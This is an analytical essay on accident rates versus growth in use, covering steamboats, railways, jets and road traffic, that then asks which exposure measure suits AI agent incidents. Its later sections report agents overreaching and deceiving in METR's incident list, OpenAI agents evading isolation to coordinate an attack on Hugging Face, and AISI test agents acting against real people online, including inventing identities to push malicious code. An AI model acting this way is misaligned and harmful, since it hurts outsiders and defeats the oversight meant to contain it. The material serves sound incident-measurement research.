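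Langlois and colleagues accept that the Act of 1852 sharply reduced explosions, but they argue that the system had never been out of control, because travel had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning. They are right about the risk per person-mile. A person travelling a given distance in 1846–50 was about half as likely to die in an explosion as someone travelling the same distance in 1825–29.

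Burke's account fits the other measures better. The yearly number of explosions nearly quadrupled over those two decades, and 644 people died from 1850 to 1852. Explosions per ton of steamboat hardly changed between the early 1830s and the late 1840s, then fell by three-quarters in the following decade. Much of the earlier improvement per person-mile may therefore have come from fuller and busier boats. The clearest improvement in the boilers came after the second Act.

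The draft goes further and suggests that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. The regressions don't test this directly, because they include no measure of research. The closest they come is a break at 1850, just after the widely distributed report, and that break was not significant. Knowledge could have spread too slowly to produce a sudden break, but then its effect could not be distinguished from that of better pumps or more experienced crews.

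## Whether accident rates fell faster than use grew

On the western rivers, steamboat traffic grew slightly faster than the rate of boiler explosions fell. The table compares this result with the other series. An asterisk marks exposure that is estimated or inferred.

| Series | Period | Growth rate (g) | Decline rate (r) | Yearly number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, passenger deaths per journey | 1847 to 1866–68 | 8.4% | 7.3% | Rose |
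| | 1866–68 to 1897–1901 | 4.6% | 7.4% | Fell |
| | 1897–1901 to 1934 | 1.1% | 0.7% | Rose slightly |
| British railways, fatal train accidents per train-kilometre | 1967 to 2019 | 0.6% | 7.4% | Fell |
| European railways, fatal train accidents per train-kilometre | 1990 to 2019 | about 1%* | 5.6% | Fell |
| American railways, passenger deaths per passenger-mile | 1929 to about 1975 | −2.7% | 1.4% | Fell |
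| | about 1975 to about 2005 | 1.5% | 3.4% | Fell |
| Jets, fatal accidents per departure | 1959 to 1969 | unknown* | at least 19.5% | Probably rose |
| | 2006–15 to 2016–25 | 2.0% | 9.2% | Fell |
| Airliners, passenger deaths per boarding | 1968–77 to 1988–97 | about 6.6%* | 6.6% | Roughly level |
| British boilers, deaths per boiler | 1860s to 1881–85 | unknown* | g + 4.1% | Fell |
| American boilers, explosions per boiler | 1880 to 1889 | unknown* | about g | Roughly level |
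| Steamboats, explosions per person-mile | 1825–29 to 1846–50 | 13.2%* | 6.9% | Rose |
| | 1846–50 to 1856–60 | 6.5%* | 15.9% | Fell |
| Steamboats, deaths per person-mile | 1825–29 to 1856–60 | 11.0%* | 6.1% | Rose |

Most of the known declines in accident rates were between 5% and 10% a year, while annual changes in use ranged from a 2.7% fall to a 13.2% rise. Whether the number of accidents rose or fell therefore depended mainly on how fast use grew. Where use is known to have grown by more than about 7% a year, the yearly number of accidents rose. Where use grew more slowly or shrank, the number was level or falling, except on British railways between 1900 and 1934, where deaths rose from 15 to 17 a year, a change that could be chance.

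This pattern describes a few technologies over periods chosen with hindsight, so 7% is not a general threshold. It also depends on the unit of exposure, since airliner boardings grew about twice as fast as jet flights in the decades before 2000.

### The learning exponent

A yearly decline rate treats safety as something that improves with the calendar. If it improves with use instead, the accident rate depends on cumulative exposure, C, which is all the miles or departures since the technology began:

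accident rate = a · C^(−b)

Here, a is a constant and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of C cuts the rate by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is one half when b = 1 and about one third when b = 0.6.

If exposure has always grown at a steady rate g, adding up all the past years gives C = E/g, where E is the present yearly exposure. At 10% growth, everything done so far equals ten years at the present level. C then grows at the same rate as E, so

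accident rate = constant · exp(−b · g · t)

and r = b · g. The yearly number of accidents grows at g − r, which is (1 − b) · g. With b below 1, accidents keep becoming more numerous for as long as growth stays steady, whether that growth is fast or slow.

A slowdown in growth changes this, because the accident rate falls at b times the growth rate of C, which is E/C. If b is 0.9 and use stops growing after a long period of 10% annual growth, C still grows by 10% a year at first. The accident rate therefore falls by 9% a year, and so does the number of accidents, because exposure is constant. Ten years later, C has doubled and both fall by 4.5% a year.

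For steamboat explosions, dividing r by g gives a b of 0.9. Adding up the yearly person-miles from Langlois and colleagues, with the 1830 figure corrected, shows that cumulative traffic grew about 197-fold from mid-1827 to mid-1858. The explosion rate fell about 21-fold over the same period, so b = ln 21 / ln 197, or about 0.6. This estimate is too low because it leaves out steamboat traffic before 1825. If traffic had also grown by 11% a year before then, b would be about 0.75.

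| Series | b as r/g | b from cumulative exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Steamboat explosions, 1825–29 to 1856–60 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| British railway deaths per journey, 1866–68 to 1897–1901 | 1.6 | about 1.1 |
| Fatal jet accidents, 2006–15 to 2016–25 | 4.6 | about 2.5 |
| British fatal train accidents, 1967 to 2019 | 12 | more than 5 |

The cumulative journeys in the second row assume steady growth between the years for which counts exist. The last row assumes that the total distance trains covered before 1967 was at least fifty times the distance they covered that year. Growth had slowed in all four cases, so cumulative exposure was growing faster than yearly exposure, and r/g overstates b.

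Even the better estimates of b vary too widely for it to be a universal constant. An exponent of 5 means that each doubling of cumulative traffic removes 97% of the risk. British trains probably became safer for reasons that had little to do with the distance they had covered.

The exponent also varies within the steamboat series. If we assume the same growth before 1825, it was about 0.5 up to 1846–50 and 1.6 afterwards. A single learning curve would hide this change, which came with the better pumps and the Act of 1852.

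### Models fitted to road deaths

The best-known models of accidents and growth come from road traffic. Oppe's *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries* (1991) models each country's traffic as a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and its deaths per vehicle-kilometre as an exponential decline over time. Multiplying the two gives total deaths, which rise and then fall.

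Oppe found that the yearly increase in traffic was largest just after 1970 in all six countries. He also found that the parameters of the two curves were related, as if deaths depended on how much traffic was added each year rather than on total traffic. Safety lagged traffic by about ten years, which he interpreted as the time needed to plan and carry out safety measures.

Koornstra builds a theory on this relation. Traffic growth leads, after a delay, to new roads and newer cars, which are safer. In his model, the death rate is proportional to some power of the growth rate of traffic several years earlier, so it falls as growth slows. In West Germany, the curve of yearly deaths closely resembles the curve of yearly traffic increases nine or ten years earlier.

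The theory also leaves much freedom in fitting the curves. Koornstra adds long cycles to the smooth curves, of 36 years for Japan, 38 for West Germany and 22 for Britain. He warns that a cycle can be separated from the underlying trend only if the data cover more than one complete cycle, but his West German data cover just 38 years. A good fit to these data is therefore weak support for the forecasts he bases on them.

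The theory fits railways poorly. According to Evans, British train-kilometres fell by 0.8% a year between 1967–71 and 1982–86, while fatal accidents per train-kilometre fell by 4.7% a year. Traffic then grew by about 1.3% a year to 2002–16, and the accident rate fell by roughly 12% a year. The 12% figure rests on only two accidents in the last fifteen years, but the decline clearly did not depend on slowing traffic growth. Koornstra says his predictions may hold only for motor traffic in democratic countries.

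Brüde and Elvik's more basic objection is that Oppe fitted his curves to road traffic data from before and after the peak in deaths, and any curve that fits such data well must have a peak. A real test has to use only the years before the peak. When Brüde and Elvik did this for Norway, their traffic curve predicted 30.8 billion vehicle-kilometres in 2013, but the actual figure was 42.5 billion. Norwegian traffic had not levelled off as expected, and deaths fell anyway because the death rate fell faster than before.

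For Sweden, by contrast, the early trends correctly put the peak in 1966 but predicted only 134 deaths in 2012, when 286 people died. The death rate fell faster after the peak than before it in Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. It fell more slowly in Sweden (5.0% a year, down from 6.7%) and at about the same pace in Denmark. Even for roads, where data are plentiful, the rate of decline over twenty years did not reliably predict the rate over the next forty.

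Brüde and Elvik think changes in safety policy probably contributed much of the improvement, but they do not measure how much. Gaudry (2023) offers a different explanation for why road deaths in 18 countries peaked between 1970 and 1974. He adds road traffic per unit of national income, which also peaked in those years, to a model that already includes income per person. If he is right, the structure of the economy affected the timing of the peak, along with traffic growth and road safety.

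### A minimum accident rate

In an exponential decline, the accident rate approaches zero. Romney Duffey and John Saull propose a curve that levels off instead. They assume that errors fall with experience at a rate proportional to the rate at which they are still occurring, as Duffey and Saull (2008) put it. The version that Duffey (2008), in *New Laws of Practice for Learning and Error Correction*, gives can be written as

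L = Lₘ + (L₀ − Lₘ) · exp(−3N)

where L is the accident rate, L₀ its initial value and Lₘ its minimum. N is the experience so far as a fraction of the most that the technology has reached. Duffey takes the 3 from a fit to about 800 data points over 200 years, and Duffey and Skjerve (2008) say that the data cover more than 60 examples.

If the minimum rate, Lₘ, is real, accidents grow roughly in proportion to use once the rate is close to that minimum, however much more experience people gain.

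The fit is less impressive than the amount of data suggests, because Duffey rescales each series by its own first value, lowest value and greatest experience. Curves that fall steeply and then flatten look alike once stretched to the same start and end. The formula is also slightly inconsistent with its own definitions, since the rate should reach its minimum at N = 1, but exp(−3) leaves 5% of the original gap between the first and lowest rates.

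Duffey also claims that the curve matches laboratory studies of individual practice almost exactly, but his own equations for those studies contradict this. Halfway through the practice, the curve gives a scaled error rate of 0.22, while the equations for the five tasks give values from about 0.18 for typesetting to 0.40 for learning syllables.

In practice, a pause in improvement also looks the same as a minimum. *Recommended Safety Management Process*, an older National Academies chapter on aircraft certification, reported that the airline accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years, while passenger-miles grew by about 5% a year. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that the rate of major accidents for Western-built jets had levelled off after a decline. Yet Boeing finds that hull losses (aircraft destroyed or not worth repairing) per departure fell by 58%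 between 2006–15 and 2016–25, so the 2008 level was not a minimum.

These episodes show that a minimum, if one exists, is hard to recognise from the accident rate alone, especially when a few accidents a year determine whether the curve looks flat.

### Calendar time or experience

Accident forecasts depend on whether safety improves with time or with use. Faster growth in use speeds up learning if safety improves with use, but just brings more accidents if safety improves with time.

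Steady growth makes the two explanations indistinguishable. When C grows at a constant rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line with the date. The logarithm of the accident rate then forms an equally straight line whether plotted against the date or log C, with a slope of −r per year or −b per unit of log C. More data from the same steady period won't separate the explanations. Researchers can tell them apart only when growth changes, or when they can compare firms or countries with different amounts of experience at the same date.

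Growth in cumulative jet flights slowed from roughly 10% a year between 1975 and 1985 to 3.4% a year between 2015 and 2025, based on Airbus's flight counts combined with Boeing's total. If risk fell with cumulative flights at a fixed learning exponent, its decline should have slowed to about a third of its earlier pace. But on Barnett's figures, the risk per boarding fell by 7.6% a year from 1968–77 to 1978–87 and by 7.3% a year from 2008–17 to 2018–22. This favours calendar time over cumulative experience as the better guide to the decline in risk, though less strongly if the relevant experience is passengers carried, because boardings grew faster than flights.

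Countries can also be compared at the same date. The table uses the yearly traffic and deaths that Brüde and Elvik list for 1950 and 1958.

| Country | Growth rate of traffic (g) | Decline rate of deaths per distance (r) | Growth in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.6% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Great Britain | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Netherlands | 9.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Sweden | 14.8% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

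The death rate fell at different speeds in the four countries, so the date alone can't explain the decline. Sweden had the fastest growth in traffic and the fastest decline in the death rate. Experience alone can't explain the decline either if all four countries had the same exponent, because r should then have been roughly proportional to g. Dutch traffic grew twice as fast as American traffic, but the death rate fell at nearly the same pace in both countries.

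Sweden's figures may also be misleading, because both columns depend on the same traffic estimate. Overestimating traffic growth by 5 percentage points a year raises the decline rate, r, by exactly 5 points. Deaths rose almost equally fast in Sweden and the Netherlands, so if Swedish traffic had really grown only as fast as Dutch traffic, the two countries would have had nearly the same decline rate. Deaths rose in all four countries, so none of them reached the break-even decline in those years.

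Comparing individual airlines or railroads could provide a sharper test. In any one year, firms in the same country have the same regulator and can buy mostly the same equipment, but they differ in how many departures or train-miles they have accumulated. Comparing them within each year removes the effect of improvements common to all of them. If firms with more cumulative exposure have lower accident rates, and each firm's rate falls faster when its own exposure grows faster, experience probably matters.

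Comparing airlines this way still has weaknesses. Those with long histories may be richer or fly easier routes. Airlines also learn from each other's accidents, so a young one can start with much of what older ones learned. The comparison would then understate the value of experience, because the whole industry would share most of it.

Some improvement also comes from replacing machines. The first two versions of the Boeing 737, the -100 and -200, have had 1.76 hull losses per million departures over their service, according to Boeing. The -300, -400 and -500 that followed have had 0.88, and the early jet types that no longer fly had 5.65. Designers could learn from the older aircraft, but airlines got the benefit only when they bought the newer ones. Because the improvement depends on both experience and the pace of replacement, separating the effects of experience and time is partly artificial.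 The newer versions also flew in later years, with better air traffic control and training, so design does not explain the whole difference.

### How much of the decline came before mass use

A technology could become safe while few people use it, or only after it has become common. One way to compare the series is to measure how much of the fall in the accident rate had happened by the time use first reached a tenth of its level at the end of the series.

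Whether accident rates fell faster than use grew depends on the scale used to compare them. A logarithmic scale treats equal percentage cuts as equal, so a fall from 40 to 20 is the same size as a fall from 2 to 1. The first fall is twenty times as large if measured by subtraction.

| Series | Use reached a tenth of its final level | Share of the years elapsed | Share of the fall, log scale | Share of the fall, plain subtraction |
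|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat explosions per person-mile, 1825–29 to 1856–60 | 1833–34 | 21% | 19% | 45% |
| British railway deaths per journey, 1847 to 2019 | about 1863 | 9% | 16% | 68% |
| Fatal jet accidents per departure, 1959 to 2016–25 | about 1969 | 16% | at least 34% | at least 86% |

For steamboats, about a fifth of the proportional improvement came before traffic reached a tenth of its 1860 level. Using the average for 1831–35 instead of 1833–34 alone raises the share to 24%. That is about what a steady yearly decline would have produced. Railways and jets improved faster in their early years than later, but most of the railways' proportional improvement came after mass use began.

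Most of the absolute fall in accident rates, however, came early, especially for jets. Waiting ten years would have reduced an early passenger's risk much more than waiting another fifty would have reduced the risk of a passenger in 1969. But far more people fly now, so the later improvements have prevented many accidents even though each reduced individual risk only slightly.

These shares are rough. The railway series begins in 1847, so it misses any improvement in the earliest years of passenger trains. The jet estimate starts in 1959, when there were very few flights, and a starting rate of 20 per million instead of 35 would lower its share on the log scale to about 27%. A tenth of the final level also depends on when a series ends, and steamboat traffic in 1860 was tiny compared with modern airline traffic.

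Most steamboat explosions happened after the early improvement in safety, whatever its scale. Of the 293 explosions in the series, 48 happened by the end of 1834. The other 245 (84%) happened when traffic was above a tenth of its 1860 level, even though travel was by then safer per person-mile.

### Minor and deadly accidents

Between 2006–15 and 2016–25, the rate of fatal jet accidents fell about twice as fast as the rate of all jet accidents. The contrast is larger between hull losses, which fell 8.7% a year per departure, and accidents in which the aircraft survived, which fell only about 2% a year. There were about 228 accidents of the second kind in the earlier decade, calculated from Boeing's percentages, and 225 in the later one, from its counts.

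Fatal accidents made up 32% of the jet accidents that Boeing recorded up to 2015 and 10% of those in 2016–25. Part of this drop may come from fuller reporting of minor damage, which would also make minor accidents appear to have improved less than they did.

The two groups also have different causes. Ten of the 36 accidents on Boeing's list for 2025 were tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft hits the runway, and none of the ten injured anyone. Preventing them would have cut the accident rate by more than a quarter but left the number of deaths unchanged. Most of the on-board deaths on the list came from one collision between an airliner and an army helicopter.

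On roads, Koornstra also finds that the death rate fell faster than the injury rate. In his curves for West Germany, deaths fall towards zero and casualties settle at around 400,000 a year. He argues that this difference counts against drivers' accumulated experience as the explanation for the decline, because drivers would have to learn to avoid deadly situations better than minor ones. The argument has some force, but drivers might also learn to slow down, which would make the remaining crashes less deadly. Stronger cars and better medical care could have the same effect even if drivers learned nothing.

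Deaths from British land boilers also fell faster than explosions, though better recording of small explosions probably accounts for some of the gap.

Deaths per person-mile on steamboats fell more slowly than explosions because larger and fuller boats put more people within reach of each boiler. Bigger aircraft could have had the same effect on jet deaths, but the average fatal jet accident killed 48 people on board up to 2015 and 36 in 2016–25, or 42 if the Air India crash is included.

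Evans finds no significant trend in deaths per fatal train accident on British railways between 1967 and 2019, so he estimates that deaths fell as fast as fatal accidents did. In the United States, the rate of all collisions and derailments has fallen somewhat faster than the passenger death rate since 1975, but the difference is too small to interpret because a single disaster can change the death rate so much.

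Minor accidents are common enough to show a trend within a few years, but they can be a misleading early measure of deadly ones. They would have badly underestimated the improvement for jets and exaggerated it for steamboats. Dekker (2024) goes further and criticises organisations that manage safety by suppressing frequent, low-impact events. He draws on Barry Turner's 1978 argument that the processes meant to prevent disasters can let the risk of one grow unnoticed. None of the series here tests that claim directly, but a falling count of minor accidents would be a poor reason to reject it.

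## What to count as an accident and as exposure for AI agents

Historical accident rates can be calculated because somebody counted departures, journeys or steamboat tonnage. Public databases of AI accidents contain no such count. The AI Incident Database, which takes its cases mainly from the news, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A later copy, used in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), held 1,405. These figures cover AI of every kind, and they don't measure how often people used the systems without trouble.

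The record is thinner for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools with some freedom in how they reach a goal. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI-testing research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR took 24 of them from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This split mostly reflects what each company chose to publish, so it does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

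A rising count can therefore mean more use, more danger per use or fuller reporting, as on the railways. Abraham and Mengesha both build their methods on this point. The point is correct, but their teams share three members, and Michael Santoro, who makes the same case in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026), has advised the same collaboration, so this is closer to one argument than to three. Newspapers have also been quick to draw conclusions without knowing which explanation applies. Four days after the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

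### Candidate denominators

When nobody publishes usage figures, researchers look for a proxy. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues use the stars that programmers give to eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halve each star's weight after two years. A star only bookmarks a project, so the person who gives it may never make a deepfake or may make thousands with that one program.

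Even with better data, analysts would still have to choose a unit of exposure. Santoro describes three units for AI in hospitals: each model output, each decision a clinician makes in response to an output, and each patient encounter in which AI plays any part. Suppose a typical encounter involves 300 outputs and 5 decisions, and AI contributes to harm in one encounter in 10,000. The rate is then one in 10,000 encounters, one in 50,000 decisions or one in 3 million outputs. Santoro adds that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible. Software suppliers therefore probably have an interest in which unit is used.

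For agents there are at least six candidates.

**Users.** Developers know how many accounts they have, and some publish the number. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. These figures do not separate people who ran agents from people who only chatted. Someone who gives an agent one task a month counts as much as someone who gives it fifty a day, and a company that serves thousands of customers through one account may count as a single user. When tasks get longer, accidents per user rise even if each action is as safe as before.

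**Runs.** A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. The developer or the company deploying the agent can count them. Like a flight, a run is something a person decides to start, which makes the rate per run easy to understand. But its boundaries are soft. If a program splits one job among ten agents, the number of runs goes up tenfold and the rate per run can fall by 90% without preventing a single accident. Longer tasks have the opposite effect. If each action has a chance h of causing an accident, a run of n actions has a chance of

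1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

which is close to n · h when that product is small. At one accident in 100,000 actions, a run of 20 actions has a risk of one in 5,000, and a run of 200 actions has a risk of about one in 500.

**Tool actions.** These include opening a web page, running a command and sending an email. The software that connects the model to its tools can log each action, but the company that operates this software and holds the log often did not train the model. The main advantage of counting actions is that the accident rate per action does not change when tasks get longer, if the risk of each action is constant. However, a simple count gives reading a file the same weight as deleting one.

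But the risk may not be constant. In both July 2026 incidents discussed below, difficult or impossible tasks seem to have led agents to try forbidden routes. An agent that has used up the legitimate options may be more dangerous per action than one that has just started, in which case the rate per action would also rise with longer tasks. The choice between runs and actions as the unit of exposure therefore depends on when in a run accidents happen, just as the choice between departures and miles depends on when in a flight they happen.

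**Tokens** are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers meter them for billing, so the totals should be accurate, but they are a poor measure of danger. If a new model reasons for twice as long before taking the same actions, the accident rate per token falls by about half. The rate also falls on long tasks if the model rereads its earlier work at every step. Suppose each action adds 1,000 tokens and the model reads everything so far each time. A run of 10 actions then uses 55,000 tokens and a run of 100 uses about 5 million, or 92 times as many. With a constant risk per action, the longer run would look about nine times as safe per token.

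**Agent-hours.** The operator's servers record how long each agent runs. This unit suits an agent that is left on permanently, such as one that watches an inbox, because it can go wrong at any time, as a steam boiler can. For other agents, the hourly rate depends on speed as well as risk. An agent that works twice as fast has twice as many accidents per hour at the same risk per action, while one that waits overnight for a person's approval lowers its rate by adding idle hours. Longer tasks leave the rate unchanged only if pace and risk per action stay the same.

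**Actions weighted by permission.** One could give reading a public page a weight of 0, editing a file that the user can restore a weight of 1, and making a payment a weight of 100. This comes closest to what exposure should mean, the opportunity for harm, but it needs data that several parties hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that users may be the only ones who know which accounts and permissions they gave an agent, and that an agent's log may not show the full state of a tool. The weights are also a matter of judgement, like those in the British railways' composite of deaths and injuries. If longer tasks come with broader permissions, weighted exposure grows faster than the number of actions, and accidents per unit of weighted exposure can fall while accidents per run rise.

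An agent may be able to do more than its formal permissions suggest. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent one another messages through an ordinary facility for installing software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Weighting actions by permission would probably have given these actions almost no weight.

### One month, three denominators

Suppose System A handles refund requests for shops and System B writes software. In one invented month, they have the following record. A "change" is an action that alters something outside the agent's own workspace, so counting changes is a simple form of weighting by permission.

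| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Tool actions | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Changes | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Accidents | 200 | 100 |
| Accidents per million runs | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accidents per million tool actions | 20 | 5 |
| Accidents per million changes | 500 | 1,000 |

System A has a fifth as many accidents per run as System B and half as many per change, but four times as many per tool action. There are enough accidents that none of these differences is due to chance.

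If B's tasks double in length the following month and everything else stays the same, it will take 40 million actions, make 200,000 changes and have about 200 accidents. Its accident rate per run will double to 2,000 per million, while its rates per action and per change will stay the same. A newspaper that measured accidents per run would report that System B had become twice as dangerous, and System B's developer could truthfully reply that no step had become riskier.

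A manager deciding whether to give System B another task needs the rate per run, and an engineer checking whether it handles risky steps better needs the rate per change. The rate per tool action is the least informative here, because 99.5% of B's actions change nothing. Publishing the number of runs, the number of changes and the average run length would let others calculate whichever rate they need.

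### Severity, near misses and tests

The usual definition of an AI incident, which Ezell and colleagues take from the OECD, is very broad. It includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether AI causes them directly or indirectly. A death would therefore count as one incident, and so does a case they mention in which an agent made a user's computer unusable. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to an incident a hazard, which is roughly a near miss.

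The obvious remedy is to sort accidents by severity. For agents, the levels could be harm the user can undo, lasting loss, and injury or death. Publishing a rate for each level is better than publishing a single weighted total, which for jets would have hidden the faster decline in fatal accidents.

METR grades its 44 cases differently, by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. The grades describe behaviour, so an agent can score high without causing any harm. Such cases are like trains passing signals at danger, which are worth counting separately from collisions.

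Near misses have the advantage of being more common, but the number recorded depends heavily on how hard people look. A developer that scans every run will find more of them than one that waits for complaints. If it starts scanning halfway through a year, its record will appear to get worse, as the Finnish figures for railway trespass did. The number also depends on which incidents are selected for publication. METR found more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating, but listed only 18 incidents from those tests, choosing the ones that seemed most interesting.

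The list also mixes these tests with 24 cases from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. The two groups need separate measures of exposure because testers deliberately set hard tasks and loosen restrictions. Harm to outsiders should still count when it begins in a test, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but it should be divided by the number of test runs, not the far larger number of customer runs.

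### One accident or 700?

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was one run, on a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

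The share of runs that took part depends on the denominator. It is 58% of the runs that found the message board, but only 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or 1.4% if it launched 50,000. The 58% is a misleading measure of how agents behave in general because the agents on the message board were an unusual group. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received accidentally impossible tasks.

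For an accident rate, the attack is best counted as one accident involving 700 runs. The agents shared information, divided up the work and attacked the same target, and isolating them properly would probably have stopped them from acting together. Similarly, a railway collision counts as one accident however many carriages it involves.

Whether we count 700 events or one greatly changes the apparent precision. If 700 events had happened independently, the Poisson model would give a standard deviation of 26, or less than 4% of the count. For a single event, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The second range more fairly describes what we can infer from one break-in about the chance of another.

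Counting only one accident would leave out that 700 agents acted together, which may be the most worrying part. One could estimate the number of accidents separately from their size, as Evans does for trains, and measure size by the runs involved or the damage.

Accidents are harder to count when a fault in a new model causes a thousand users to lose files in one week, with no contact between the agents. Under the practice for trains and aircraft, these would count as a thousand accidents, because two crashes caused by the same design fault count as two. They are not independent, however, so a statistician should group them by model version before calculating a confidence interval.

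### A rate from 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, provides a count of failures with a known number of runs, which the databases lack. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

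That is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. AISI attributes 2 of the 19 separate actions to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
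| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI ran each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, one would expect about 26 to include unsanctioned action instead of 10.

These intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that the runs were independent. In fact, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Depending on the purpose, these events can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. AISI describes them as one incident.

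None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Hacking is also an unusual task in which deception is often useful. But the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behavior, since some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

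The numerator also includes failed attempts, which is a second reason why multiplying 8% by the number of runs that customers start each day would be wrong. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The figure would be most useful as a baseline. If AISI repeated the challenge under the same conditions with next year's models, it could measure the change in the rate. But AISI is now sensibly restricting internet access in such tests, so a lower figure next time would not prove that the models had become safer.

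### Estimating a trend from incomplete records

Mengesha and colleagues try to work out whether a harm is becoming more common per use when records of both the harm and the use are incomplete. The analyst begins with a question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. Without this step, two people can easily count different things under the same name.

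The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a compulsory register;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a range from experts;
4. no estimate at all, if the experts cannot agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. It falls into one of four classes, unless either trend is too uncertain to classify it.

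| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The term "mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it should. It requires only that the accident rate falls while use grows, so total harm may still be rising.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is about chatbots, not agents. They consider conversations in which Americans seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. The risk event is the bad reply, whether or not anyone comes to harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this percentage to all American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million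 a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, and get about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They estimate the quality of the replies from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, assuming that 60% were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million conversations with bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure grew threefold and harm about 1.7-fold, so harm per conversation fell by roughly 44%. In continuous terms, exposure grew by about 110% over the year (g) and harm per conversation declined by about 59% (r), well short of the 110% decline needed to keep total harm constant.

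They treat each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure estimate as uncertain by a factor of 1.5. Their calculation gives a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 31.6% to unclassifiable and 9.8% to escalating. On their assumptions, harm per conversation clearly falls in about 82% of simulated cases and clearly rises in about 14%. The method then deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the simulations disagree about the direction, so the 58.6% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell.

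Mengesha and colleagues also don't simulate the most important uncertainty, which is in the share of bad replies. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by that share, so dividing harm by exposure returns the same share, averaged over the year. An error in the number of users would largely cancel out. Any estimate of whether chatbots improved therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's evaluations, which they also apply to its competitors and to early 2024, which predates the oldest model that OpenAI evaluated. Those evaluations used especially challenging conversations, so the total of 4 million is probably too high. If the true share of bad replies was a tenth as large in both years, the total would fall to 400,000 and the trend would stay the same.

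Even so, the estimate is far better than a count of news reports. A search of the OECD's database, which collects cases from the news, found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left only one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 and 12 matches for the same years, but two of the 2025 entries were broad stories about many users, which raised the estimated number of harmful conversations from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 12 described safety tests.

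The method fails on a question about cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many of the large financial firms that attackers target with the help of AI suffer a data breach. In yearly reports by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The firm's size was unknown in more than two-thirds of the sector's cases, so it is unclear whether breaches at large firms rose or fell. The reports also do not separate breaches by whether attackers used AI.

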